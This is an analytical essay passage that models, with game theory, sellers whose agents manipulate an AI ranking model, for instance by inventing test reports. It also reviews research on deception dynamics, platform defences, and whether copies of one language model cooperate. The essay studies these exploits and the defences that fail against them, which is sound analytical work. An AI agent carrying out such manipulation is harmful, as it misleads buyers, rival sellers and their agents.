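With δ = 0.55, the sellers can sustain restraint when the exploit always works but not when it works half the time. A defence that lowers the success rate p from 1 to 0.5 cuts the immediate gain from manipulation by a little over half, but it cuts the later loss from retaliation by two thirds. The loss falls more because most of it comes from rounds in which both exploits succeed, and halving p cuts the chance of that by three quarters. With these numbers, restraint fails when p is between about 0.33 and 0.70 and holds outside that range.

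Whether a weak exploit is worth using also depends on its cost. If c stays at 0.05, no one would use an exploit that works less than 10% of the time. But if weaker exploits cost less, with c = 0.1p, the threshold is 0.8/(1 + (1 − β)p), which rises towards 0.8 as p approaches zero. Hu points out that manipulation can then stay tempting against a very good defence, though by that stage it has little effect on the sellers. At p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, joint manipulation leaves each seller with 0.486 instead of 0.5.

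Hu also describes "futile" defences, which limit how reliable an exploit can be without reducing what a manipulator can earn. Suppose that c = 0.05, β = 0.2 and δ = 0.55, as before, and that Alder can choose any p up to a cap, knowing that Birch will retaliate with an exploit of the same strength. Breaking the restraint is then worth 1 + 0.5p − 0.489p², which peaks at 1.128 when p is about 0.51. Refraining is worth 1.111. Lowering the cap from 1 to 0.6 doesn't change Alder's payoff, because Alder would have chosen 0.51 anyway. A cap of 0.4 reduces the payoff to 1.122, which is still more than refraining is worth. Alder does better by refraining only if the cap is below about 0.33.

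But Birch should retaliate at full strength rather than match Alder's weaker exploit, because a more reliable exploit always earns more in a given round when every exploit costs the same. That threat deters Alder from manipulating at any strength if the cap is 1, but not if the cap is 0.6. With the lower cap, Alder can break the restraint at p = 0.6 and earn 1.124 even if both sellers use the strongest exploit available from then on. The partial defence does harm in this case, because restraint would have held without it.

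The effect depends on assuming that retaliation is permanent and that the two exploits succeed or fail independently. Under tit-for-tat, the sellers never manipulate in the same round, so double successes don't matter, and halving p in the table above lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. Independence is questionable when both sellers use the same trick on the same model. If success depends on whether the developer has fixed the weakness yet, either both exploits work or neither does. The chance of a double success is then p instead of p², and the threshold becomes (1 − 2c/p)/(2 − β). Halving p now lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.44, so the weaker exploit makes restraint easier.

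Real cases probably lie somewhere in between, because the model's random sampling of words can make an exploit work for one seller and fail for the other. A partial defence becomes less risky for a developer as the model's errors depend more on a stable weakness and less on chance.

### Unequal, hidden and numerous rivals

Birch's exploit may be weaker than Alder's. Suppose Alder's works 80% of the time and Birch's 50%, with the other numbers unchanged. Hu's formulas give a threshold of 0.81 for Alder and 0.29 for Birch. Alder has more to gain from manipulating and less to fear from retaliation, so restraint depends on Alder's patience. If the sellers differ in costs or patience, the one with the cheaper exploit or the lower δ is likely to break the restraint. If only Alder has found the weakness, Birch can't use it to retaliate, so the repeated game gives Alder no reason to refrain until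 Birch finds it too.

Hu's sellers also split the market equally when neither manipulates. In Ivaldi and colleagues' pricing model, a firm with market share s needs a δ of at least 1 − s to keep colluding, so a firm with 20% of the market needs 0.8. Small firms need a higher δ because they have more sales to capture and less to lose in a price war. By the same reasoning, a low-ranked seller may be harder to deter from manipulating a ranking than the market leader.

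Retaliation also requires evidence. If Alder's listing suddenly rises, Birch may not be able to tell whether the cause is an exploit, a better product or an update to the model. If Birch notices manipulation only when it works, Alder's failed attempts go unpunished, and the threshold in the original example rises from 0.51 to 0.56.

False alarms also make collusion harder to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues discuss a market in which demand sometimes vanishes by chance, so a firm with no sales can't tell bad luck from a rival's price cut. If firms ignored bad rounds, each could cheat and blame luck, so they have to start price wars that are sometimes undeserved. With a 10% chance of vanished demand, the threshold in their model rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and if the chance exceeds 50%, collusion is impossible. Sellers who depend on an opaque ranking could well face more of this uncertainty than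 firms that can look up each other's prices.

It may be unclear what counts as manipulation. Hu's sellers either attack or refrain, but real sellers can exaggerate a little. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who can move their text any distance from the original, with a penalty that grows with the distance. If the system cites only the text closest to its answer, some of these games have no stable outcome, because some publisher can always gain by rewriting again. When the system spreads citations more smoothly, using a common formula called softmax, the rewriting usually settled down in simulations, although the theory doesn't guarantee it. In the unstable case, Alder and Birch would have no settled level of honesty to return to, and any rule about when to retaliate would have to set a threshold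 on a continuous scale.

With more than two sellers, Hu finds that the required δ falls as more of them manipulate at once, because each successful manipulator gets a smaller share. The formula for this case wrongly gives every manipulator a share that only the successful ones receive, so for two sellers it produces a Q of 0.368 instead of 0.208. The conclusion still holds after correction, but it is about more sellers manipulating in a market of fixed size. If instead the market gains sellers and only one of them considers breaking the restraint, the corrected payoffs give a threshold of 0.51 for two sellers, 0.68 for three and 0.79 for five. Ivaldi and colleagues find almost the same pattern in pricing, where the threshold for n firms is 1 − 1/n, which rises with n because each firm has a smaller share to protect and a larger one to take.

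### When the market or the platform responds

The prisoner's dilemma in Hu's game comes from competition for a limited number of customers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) analyses one market where prices are fixed and every unit sells. There, one seller's deception harms only the buyers, so the sellers face no prisoner's dilemma and have no reason to restrain one another. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, market growth has the milder effect of making restraint easier, as long as it doesn't attract new sellers. Growth of 5% a round is equivalent to multiplying δ by 1.05.

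Hu also assumes that a single successful exploit does not harm the market. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, give a reason to doubt this. They simulated five rounds in which a supplier rewrote its documents to attract citations while a platform warned its model about such rewriting. The documents accumulated unsupported claims, and the answers became less useful than they would have been without manipulation.

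For example, suppose that in Alder's case one successful exploit shrinks the market to 0.8. T then falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the threshold for restraint falls from 0.51 to 0.30. Manipulation is still dominant in a single round, but much easier to deter, because a lone manipulator now bears part of the damage it does.

A platform that penalises manipulation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Xu and colleagues' model, the platform can't observe the supplier's strategy and has to infer it from documents before and after rewriting. If good documents tend to contain the same features as manipulative ones, a penalty for those features hurts good documents too. For example, honest sellers also cite numbered test reports. Beyond a certain point, the platform does best not to penalise the shared features at all.

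The researchers therefore propose rewarding rewrites that make checkable facts more prominent, such as a battery life already stated in the original document. Their method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a score that combines defence and usefulness. However, it checks a rewrite against the seller's own original, so if Alder's first listing already contained the fictitious report number, a rewrite that displayed it more prominently could earn the reward.

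### When the rivals also reason with the model

So far, Birch's exploit has only taken customers from Alder. In the pump example, it can also lead Alder's buying agent to overpay. Let h be the loss a seller suffers through its own decisions when its rival's exploit succeeds, and suppose the exploit works on the ranking and the targeted seller's agent together. Alder then expects to lose a further ph whenever Birch manipulates, whatever Alder does. T and R stay the same, while Q and S both fall by ph.

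With h = 0.25 and the original numbers, Q falls from 0.208 to 0.008 and S from 0.1 to −0.1. As in the weekly example, a loss that Alder can't avoid by refraining changes nothing in a single round. In the repeated game it matters a great deal, because retaliation now hurts more. The threshold becomes

δ ≥ (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p² + 2ph),

which is about 0.38 here. If δ is 0.45, two sellers that are only judged by the model will manipulate, while two that also reason with it can sustain restraint. The cautious manager who objects that "it would work on us too" therefore has a point, provided that Birch can find the exploit, notice when Alder uses it, and reach Alder's agents with it. If Alder repairs only its own agent, its threshold goes back to 0.51 while Birch's stays at 0.38, and at δ = 0.45 Alder again has reason to manipulate.

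Harm from a seller's own exploit works differently, because the seller can avoid it by refraining. As a further illustration, let s be Alder's loss when its own successful exploit also misleads its own agents, as when its maintenance planner relies on the invented seal life. This loss reduces T and Q by ps. With the original numbers, manipulation remains dominant if s is below 0.135. Between 0.135 and 0.375 it pays only if Birch refrains, and above 0.375 it doesn't pay even then. In the middle range, the grim trigger also stops being a credible deterrent. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that retaliation deters only if carrying it out is in the retaliator's interest, and here each seller would rather stop than keep manipulating while the other does.

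Governments face a similar choice when they find a flaw in software that they and their rivals both use. In *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia model nations that can either tell the vendor about the flaw, which protects everyone, or keep it secret as a weapon and remain exposed themselves. Hu's sellers have no option to report a weakness, but real sellers could tell the model's developer, which could end the joint manipulation. Alder's payoff falls from 0.208 to 0.1 if it alone stops manipulating, but both sellers' payoffs return to 0.5 if it reports the weakness and the developer removes it, at least until one of them finds another weakness.

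## Does manipulation pay less as more agents do it?

In a large market, Alder may not know what its next rival will do, but it may know roughly how common manipulation is. Suppose a share x of the sellers manipulate, and each customer's request sets two randomly chosen sellers against each other. With probability 1 − x, Alder meets a seller who refrains, and manipulating earns it T − R more than refraining would. With probability x, it meets another manipulator, and manipulating earns it Q − S more. The average gain from manipulating is therefore

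(1 − x)(T − R) + x(Q − S).

A payoff is frequency-dependent if it changes with the share of the population that behaves in a certain way. Alder rarely meets the same rival twice in this market, so the threat of retaliation plays no part.

With Hu's payoffs, the gain is p/2 − c − x(1 − β)p²/2, where p is the chance that an exploit succeeds, c is its cost and β is the share of the market that remains when two exploits succeed together. Hu doesn't study random matching in a large population, so the figures below are a new calculation from those payoffs, with p = 0.8 and β = 0.4 as before.

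| Share who manipulate | Payoff from refraining | Payoff from manipulating, c = 0.1 | Payoff from manipulating, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

### Falling returns may not stop anyone

When an exploit costs 0.1, the gain from using it falls from 0.30 to 0.108 as manipulation spreads. Because the gain never reaches zero, everyone ends up manipulating and earning 0.208 instead of 0.50. The earnings of sellers who refrain drop by four fifths, from 0.50 to 0.10. A manipulator's earnings also drop, by about three quarters, which might lead its owner to conclude that the trick has stopped working. Alder should compare what it earns by manipulating with what it would earn now by refraining, not with what it earned last year.

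When the exploit costs 0.3, the gain from manipulating starts at 0.10 and reaches zero once about 52% of sellers manipulate. Manipulators earn more than other sellers below that share and less above it, so their number moves back toward 52% and the mixture is stable. The mixture can consist of 52% of sellers always manipulating or every seller manipulating 52% of the time. Everyone earns about 0.29, far below 0.50, even though nearly half the market behaves honestly.

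Making manipulation more expensive can leave sellers worse off. Until the cost c reaches 0.208, every seller still manipulates, so the extra cost lowers payoffs from 0.208 to 0.10. As c rises further, some sellers stop manipulating and payoffs recover, but they don't return to 0.208 until c is about 0.26.

If sellers also reason with the model, rivals' exploits lower every seller's payoff but don't change the share of sellers who manipulate. With c = 0.3 and a loss of 0.25 each time a rival's exploit misleads a seller's buying agent, everyone's payoff drops from 0.29 to about 0.19, and 52% of sellers still manipulate. If Alder's exploit misleads its own planners, the loss has the same effect as a higher c. With c = 0.1, all sellers would manipulate without this loss, but a loss of 0.25 per successful exploit lowers the gain from manipulating by 0.2, so only 52% do.

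Manipulation can also start to pay only once it is common. This never happens with Hu's payoffs, but a penalty could cause it. Suppose the marketplace can inspect only a limited number of listings, so that a lone manipulator expects to lose 0.4 in penalties and this expected loss shrinks steadily to zero as manipulation spreads to everyone. With c = 0.1, the gain from manipulating rises from −0.10 for a lone manipulator to 0.108 when everyone manipulates, and it crosses zero when about 48% do. Manipulation dies out if it starts below that share and spreads to everyone if it starts above it. Two marketplaces with identical rules could therefore have opposite outcomes, and a brief crackdown could have a lasting effect if it pushed the share below 48%.

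### How manipulation spreads

Replicator dynamics is a model of population change in which types that earn more than the average grow in share. It comes from biology, where the payoff is offspring, but it can also describe imitation. As Heller and Mohlin (2019) explain in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, a newcomer picks someone to copy, and the chance of picking a given person is proportional to that person's payoff. With two behaviours, the share of manipulators changes at the rate

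dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (gain from manipulating).

The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves alike, because there are either few manipulators to copy or few sellers left to convert.

Suppose a type that earns 0.1 more than the average grows by about 10% a month. With c = 0.1, manipulation then takes about 17 months to spread from 1% of sellers to 50%, and another 35 months to reach 99%. A platform's operators might see the spread slow down in the third year and conclude that it would stop on its own, even though almost every seller would eventually manipulate.

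The equation assumes that sellers switch a few at a time. If many sellers' agents run on the same model, an update to that model could change all of them at once and push the market past a threshold like the 48% above.

### Bluffing and partly honest signals

Biologists use frequency dependence to explain why animals bluff. A weak animal that copies a strong one's threat display can scare off rivals as long as most such displays are honest. As bluffs become more common, rivals do better by attacking despite the display, and bluffing no longer benefits the weak animal. Honest displays and bluffs can therefore coexist.

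*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) studies a similar balance in a game about begging. A child is either needy or healthy and can send a costly signal. Its parent can't see the child's condition and has to decide whether to give up some food. The two are related, so each counts part of the other's welfare as its own. The parent wants to feed only a needy child, but a healthy child also wants the food. If the signal is costly enough, only needy children send it. If it is less costly, there can be a hybrid equilibrium, in which some healthy children signal too and parents respond only some of the time.

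For example, suppose going without food lowers a needy child's welfare by 0.8 and a healthy child's by 0.4, while giving up the food lowers the parent's by 0.3. Signaling lowers the child's welfare by 0.05, a quarter of children are needy, and each side gives the other's welfare half the weight of its own. In the hybrid equilibrium, a third of healthy children bluff, so half of all signals are genuine. The food is then worth an average of 0.6 to a child who signals. The parent counts half of that, which matches the 0.3 it loses by giving up the food. Parents feed 20% of the children who signal, which is just enough for a healthy child's expected gain from bluffing to offset the 0.05 it loses by signaling.

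If the signal's cost doubles to 0.10, parents feed more of the children who signal (40%), but the share of healthy children who bluff stays at a third. Bluffing stops only when the cost rises above 0.25. Stable honesty can also require a cost so high that both sides would be better off without the signal, as in a 1997 result by the biologist Carl Bergstrom and colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine (2013).

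This kind of balance needs receivers who learn. A language model with fixed parameters won't generally give test reports less weight when sellers elsewhere start inventing them. The check that holds back bluffing animals is therefore missing until someone retrains the model or changes its instructions. In Hu's game, the gain falls for a different reason, because successful manipulators spoil the market together.

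Even with learning, the outcome can depend on where a population starts. In Kane and Zollman's game, a population in which no child signals is also stable. For each kind of signalling, they simulated 1,000 random versions of the game in which it was possible, each with 1,000 starting populations. Partly honest signalling was much more likely to evolve than fully honest signalling.

The balance can also be quite unsteady. *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria* (Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton, 2025) reports simulations that included the random noise of real evolution, in which populations moved towards hybrid equilibria but often swung drastically around them. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes some evidence from people, a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which players with conflicting interests developed partly informative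 communication.

### What if some agents pay to check?

Alder could also choose not to manipulate and pay to look up other sellers' test reports. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) studies Deceiver's Game X, which includes this option. Deceivers mislead others, truth-tellers are honest but never check, and investigators are honest and give up some of their payoff to check.

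The payoffs measure relative advantage, so whatever one side gains the other loses. In the main simulations, a deceiver gets a benefit of 0.5 from a truth-teller, but deceiving lowers its payoff by 0.4. Checking lowers an investigator's payoff by 0.25. A deceiver therefore gets 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 against a truth-teller and 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 against an investigator, whose loss from checking counts as the deceiver's gain.

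| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Truth-teller | −0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigator | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

As in rock, paper, scissors, each type beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. Deceivers thrive when truth-tellers are common, which then lets investigators spread. Once investigators have driven out most of the deceivers, truth-tellers do better because checking lowers the investigators' payoff, and the cycle starts again. This happens only when deceiving lowers an agent's payoff by between 0.25 and 0.5. Below that range, deceivers beat both other types, and above it they lose to both.

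The payoffs also determine the balance point that the shares circle around, which is 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. The deceivers' share equals the cost of checking divided by the benefit of deception, so halving that cost halves their share to 25%. The investigators' share stays at 20%. A cheap public register of test reports could therefore reduce deception without more firms checking.

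Song and colleagues also added a penalty for exposed deceivers, but it didn't stop the cycles or stabilise truth-telling. This result is weak evidence about real penalties, because in their formula a larger penalty setting shrinks the deceiver's loss when deceiving costs more than checking. A setting of 0.4 cuts the loss from 0.15 to 0.09.

In their main experiment, some of the 900 simulated agents had a fixed behaviour and the rest copied more successful partners. Agents that always told the truth made deception more common, while agents that always investigated made truth-telling more common. The table shows the largest effect in each kind of network, with the share of fixed agents in brackets. In a scale-free network, a few agents have far more connections than the rest.

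| Network | Deceivers, with fixed truth-tellers | Truth-tellers, with fixed investigators |
|---|---|---|
| everyone connected | 70.0% (30%) | 80.0% (20%) |
| square grid | 85.1% (13%) | 66.0% (29%) |
| scale-free | 88.8% (2%) | 74.1% (1%) |

Judging by the payoffs, fixed truth-tellers seem to do more harm by discouraging investigation than by giving deceivers easy targets. A deceiver gains 0.10 from each encounter with a truth-teller, but an investigator loses 0.25, so checking looks wasteful when many partners are honest. Song and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to the easy targets.

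The effects weakened when Song and colleagues fixed more agents than the table shows, and they conclude that fixing more agents is not always better. In the fully connected population, the decline after the peak may only mean that fewer agents were free to change. Once 30% of agents always tell the truth, investigators always earn less than deceivers and die out, so every free agent should become a deceiver. Those agents make up exactly 70% of the population, which is the reported peak. Similarly, once 20% always investigate, the other 80% should all tell the truth. This explanation requires the paper's percentages to be shares of all agents. The paper describes them as shares of the free agents only, but these two figures make more sense as shares of all agents.

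The game leaves out some things that matter to Alder. Its investigators never make mistakes, and two deceivers who meet don't harm each other, whereas two successful manipulators in Hu's game shrink the market. Song and colleagues also cite earlier work on this game by Sarkadi and Lewis, in which deception was stable only when agents cared about doing better than others, not when they cared only about their own payoffs. Sellers competing for places in a ranking are close to the first case, because one can rise only if another falls.

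### Can everyone end up lying and believing?

In Deceiver's Game X, victims of deception can become deceivers, but in *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025), each agent is permanently a sender or a receiver. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies, and a receiver decides whether to believe the report. The receiver wins by ending up with the right answer, and otherwise the sender wins. Agents copy only others in the same role.

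In the replicator equations for this game, lying and believing rise and fall in endless cycles. Lying spreads while more than half the receivers believe what they hear, and believing declines while more than half the senders lie. But these equations assume an infinitely large population. In simulations with finite populations, chance eventually eliminated one behaviour on each side, and the population stopped changing. It could end up with only lying senders and believing receivers, in which case the senders won every time.

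A single disbeliever in that population would win every round, but the believers never discover this because they learn only by copying and no disbelievers are left to copy. Song and colleagues prevent this by letting their agents switch behaviour at random on rare occasions. The result therefore applies to populations that never experiment. A population of buying agents that share a model and instructions might come close to that, at least until an owner tries something different.

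Vieira and Fontanari also found that the side with more at stake, meaning a larger difference between its payoffs from winning and losing, tends to lose. Its players switch more readily after seeing someone do better, so that side is likely to settle on one behaviour first, which the slower side then learns to exploit. If receivers have twice as much at stake as senders, senders nearly always win in large populations. In about half of those cases, senders lie to receivers who believe them, and in the other half they tell the truth to receivers who don't. With equal stakes, all four combinations of sender and receiver behaviour are equally likely.

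### When the same firms buy and sell

Every firm in the pump example both buys and sells, so universal manipulation in the weekly version leaves each one $1,000 worse off. Each would gain from a remedy that stopped everyone, even though none has a reason to stop alone. If some firms only sold and others only bought, universal manipulation would leave every seller $2,000 better off, and sellers would want it to continue.

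Imitation also works differently, because firms that copy a successful rival may copy both how it sells and how it buys. For example, a firm that invents test reports for its products might prosper because its buying agent is careful, but its imitators could copy the invented reports too.

Heller and Mohlin treat such firms as players in one larger game, in which chance assigns the roles and each strategy specifies what to do in both. In their model, agents can become more sophisticated at a cost, which gives them some chance of deceiving less sophisticated agents. Without deception, agents can see each other's preferences and respond to them. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is then stable only if the gain from defecting, T − R, is no greater than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the lowest value, across levels of sophistication, of the cost of the extra sophistication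 divided by the chance that it fools an unsophisticated opponent.

In the weekly example, T − R is 2. If the skill costs 1 and works 40% of the time, the effective cost is 2.5 and cooperation is stable. If it works 60% of the time, the effective cost is about 1.7 and no stable state exists. Heller and Mohlin suspect that the population would then cycle between naive cooperation and periods of deception. However, if agents sometimes fail to see each other's preferences, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't stable at any cost of deception.

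The model also assumes that equally sophisticated agents can't deceive each other, and its main result holds only if the chance that they can is small. Two instances of the same AI model are equally sophisticated, but a trick that fools one will probably fool the other. With this shared weakness, Alder gains 2 from manipulating, whatever the value of x. If learning the trick protected Alder from it, Alder would earn 3 against another manipulator instead of 2, and the gain from manipulating would rise from 2 when nobody else did it to 3 when everybody else did.

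## Do agents on the same model choose alike, and should that deter a manipulator?

So far, Alder has had to worry about how Birch might retaliate and how many other sellers use the same trick. A shared model might give Alder a reason to hold back even in a single round with no chance of retaliation. Alder's selling agent could reason like this:

1. Birch's selling agent runs on the same procedure as I do.
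2. It faces the same choice.
3. So if I manipulate, it probably will too, and if I refrain, it will probably refrain.
4. I should therefore compare joint manipulation, which pays each of us 0.208 in Hu's game, with joint restraint, which pays 0.5.

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this kind of reasoning superrationality. A superrational player assumes that equally rational players in the same position will reach the same answer, and picks the answer that is best if everyone gives it.

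Philosophers often discuss the extreme case, a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who is certain to think as you do. In the 1970s, Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out that this case closely resembles Newcomb's problem (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*). In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more, yet it is the people who take only the closed box who usually find the million. The twin's choice in the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

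### How alike must the agents be?

Let q be the probability that Birch's agent makes the same choice as Alder's, whichever choice that is. Refraining is then worth qR + (1 − q)S to Alder, and manipulating is worth qQ + (1 − q)T. Refraining is worth more if

q > (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − Q)).

With T = 0.8, R = 0.5, Q = 0.208 and S = 0.1, refraining has the higher expected payoff when q is above about 0.71. At q = 0.9, refraining is worth 0.46 and manipulating 0.27. At q = 0.6, refraining is worth 0.34 and manipulating 0.44. With the weekly payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, the threshold is 0.83. The threshold is above one half in any prisoner's dilemma, because the difference between T and S is always larger than the difference between R and Q.

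A shared weakness lowers the threshold to 0.65 if, as before, a seller loses 0.25 each time a rival's exploit misleads the seller's own buying agent. A seller that reasons with the model can therefore be somewhat less sure of a match than a seller that the model only ranks, and still have reason not to manipulate.

But a high rate of agreement isn't enough to deter a manipulator. Suppose Alder knows from extensive testing that the model manipulates 90% of the time in this situation, and that each instance's choice is independently random. Two instances then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is well above 0.71. Yet if Alder refrains, Birch still manipulates 90% of the time, so Alder's restraint isn't evidence that Birch will refrain too.

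Now suppose Alder hasn't tested the model and thinks it equally likely that the model manipulates 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Two instances still match 82% of the time, but the chance of a match is now the same whether Alder's agent manipulates or refrains, because its choice is evidence of which kind of model both firms have. The argument for restraint therefore works only if Alder is unsure how the model behaves. An agent that is still deliberating may well be unsure, even if its firm has tested the model and is not.

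### Should Alder count evidence or only effects?

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the agent's choice, so it favours restraint whenever q is above the threshold. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. Alder's agent can't affect what Birch's agent does, so a causal theorist holds fixed the probability that Birch manipulates. Manipulation is the dominant strategy with these payoffs, so it has the higher expected payoff whatever that probability is, even against a perfect twin.

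A causal theorist might compare restraint to pushing up the needle of a barometer. A high reading indicates fine weather, but pushing the needle won't stop the rain. An evidential theorist can answer that pushing the needle breaks its link with the air pressure, whereas Alder's reasoning remains linked to Birch's because the same model produces both. If the agents are exact copies with no randomness, one can't manipulate while the other refrains, so neither can get the 0.8 payoff for manipulating alone. Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly treats the two choices as results of one computation.

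The evidential theorist can also point out that twins who refrain earn 0.5 each and twins who manipulate earn 0.208. The causal theorist's best reply is that the restrained twins were lucky to face restrained rivals, and that either would have earned 0.8 by manipulating against the same rival. Thinking alike doesn't by itself favour restraint either, because if manipulation is the rational choice, both copies will choose it. A causal theorist could still advise the model's developer to train every copy to refrain, since the developer's decision affects both agents' choices, while Alder controls only its own.

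Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, doubt they can settle which decision theory is right. But they cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models held attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, future selling agents may find the argument for restraint more persuasive than today's agents do, whether or not it is sound.

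### Agents that can check each other

Two lines of research avoid this dispute by letting each agent's behaviour depend on what the other agent is like. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the first, program equilibrium, in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's before it acts. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains, two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

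Suppose Alder's program refrains if Birch's program is identical to it and manipulates otherwise. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls this kind of program a CliqueBot. If Birch submits the same program, both firms earn 0.5. If Birch submits anything else, it earns at most 0.208. Neither firm gains by switching, and a causal theorist can agree, because Birch's choice of program now affects what Alder's program does. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), which extends superrational reasoning to games with unequal players, contrasts superrational players, who assume they would still match if one of them had chosen differently, with these programs, which only detect a mismatch and punish it.

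CliqueBots are fragile, since a single extra space in Birch's program would make Alder's manipulate. A sturdier program refrains with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after an average of 19 simulations, when one program refrains without simulating the other. Every earlier program in the chain then refrains too. A firm whose program always manipulates would earn only 0.24 against it (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.208). The method fails if an agent can tell a simulation from a real encounter and refrains only in the simulation.

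Program equilibrium doesn't guarantee restraint. If both firms submit programs that always manipulate, neither gains by changing its program, so joint manipulation is still an equilibrium. More generally, program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Agents also rarely have full access to each other's workings, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. For neural networks, full access would require at least one model to take as input another at least as large as itself.

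Their alternative, similarity-based cooperation, gives each agent only a number that measures how differently the two agents make the current decision. Each firm chooses a threshold in advance, and its agent cooperates if its number is no higher than the threshold. In their main example, the number is the gap between the two firms' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so the first agent cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, which happens 25% of the time, and the second if its noise is at most 0.5, which happens 50% of the time.

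If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one firm lowers its threshold to 0.9 to try to exploit the other. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so its own agent cooperates 80% of the time and its rival's 90%. In the paper's game, a player gains 1 by defecting and 3 when the other player cooperates. The firm therefore gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 from its rival's, so it does better to leave its threshold at 1.

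In this example, cooperation holds only if the other player loses at least twice what the defector gains. The weekly pump example doesn't meet this condition, because the trick's user gains 2 and its victim loses 3. Alder would gain 0.4 and lose 0.3 by lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.9. If the victim lost 4 or more, Alder would have no reason to lower the threshold. A more damaging shared weakness can make restraint easier to sustain, as it did in the repeated game.

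Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, telling agents a single number for how different they are can support every cooperative outcome that full access to each other's programs can. Learning to cooperate is harder. They trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation scored −1 and joint defection −5. Networks that started from random settings generally ended up defecting, with an average score of −5.26 over 26 runs. The researchers then added an earlier stage of training, in which each network learned to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. In 26 of 28 runs, the networks began by cooperating almost fully, partly unlearned this while training against each other, and settled on partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 runs was −2.77.

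Alder and Birch lack a trustworthy number for how alike they are. A seller can easily announce which base model it uses, but that doesn't reveal the agent's instructions. The agents may also have only their own judgement to go on.

### Do instances of one language model match?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Each model answered 12 such questions 50 times under each of three conditions. In the first, any valid answer would do. In the second, the model earned a reward only if its answer matched that of another language model, and in the third only if the answers differed. They also gave the same tasks to 301 people, who played with other people. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

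| | Any answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| two instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| average over all pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Instances of one model agreed with each other far more than people did, even when agreement wasn't rewarded, but they also changed their answers depending on the rewards. The models named the number 1 in 5.8% of answers when any number would do, and in 78.8% when matching was rewarded.

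Models did worse when they had to give different answers. Copies of Google's Gemma3-27B still matched 93% of the time. The models could produce alternatives, though. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random, agreement between copies of the same model fell to 12%.

This difficulty matters in a snowdrift game, because two instances of one model may struggle to coordinate so that one manipulates and the other refrains. If both manipulate when the exploit costs 0.3, each earns only 0.008. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen, because its task, naming a city, harms nobody. Its agreement rates also can't be used as q, because q applies to a choice between two actions and has to hold for each of them.

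Experiments on social dilemmas are more relevant. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. Two instances of such a model would choose alike, but both would defect. The argument for restraint can help only if knowing that they think alike changes what they do.

### What happens when a model expects to face a copy?

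Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and told each to maximise its own points. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Other prompts gave a figure, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

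The models' written reasoning helps explain the switch. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would copy their choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Under those assumptions, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 50%. (A score of 50% corresponds to a q of 0.75 if a player that doesn't copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect.) When the researchers made cooperation more valuable, three models began cooperating almost fully at scores of only 10% to 30%, broadly as the calculation predicts. Throughout their reasoning, the models expressed concern for their own payoff but rarely for the players' combined payoff.

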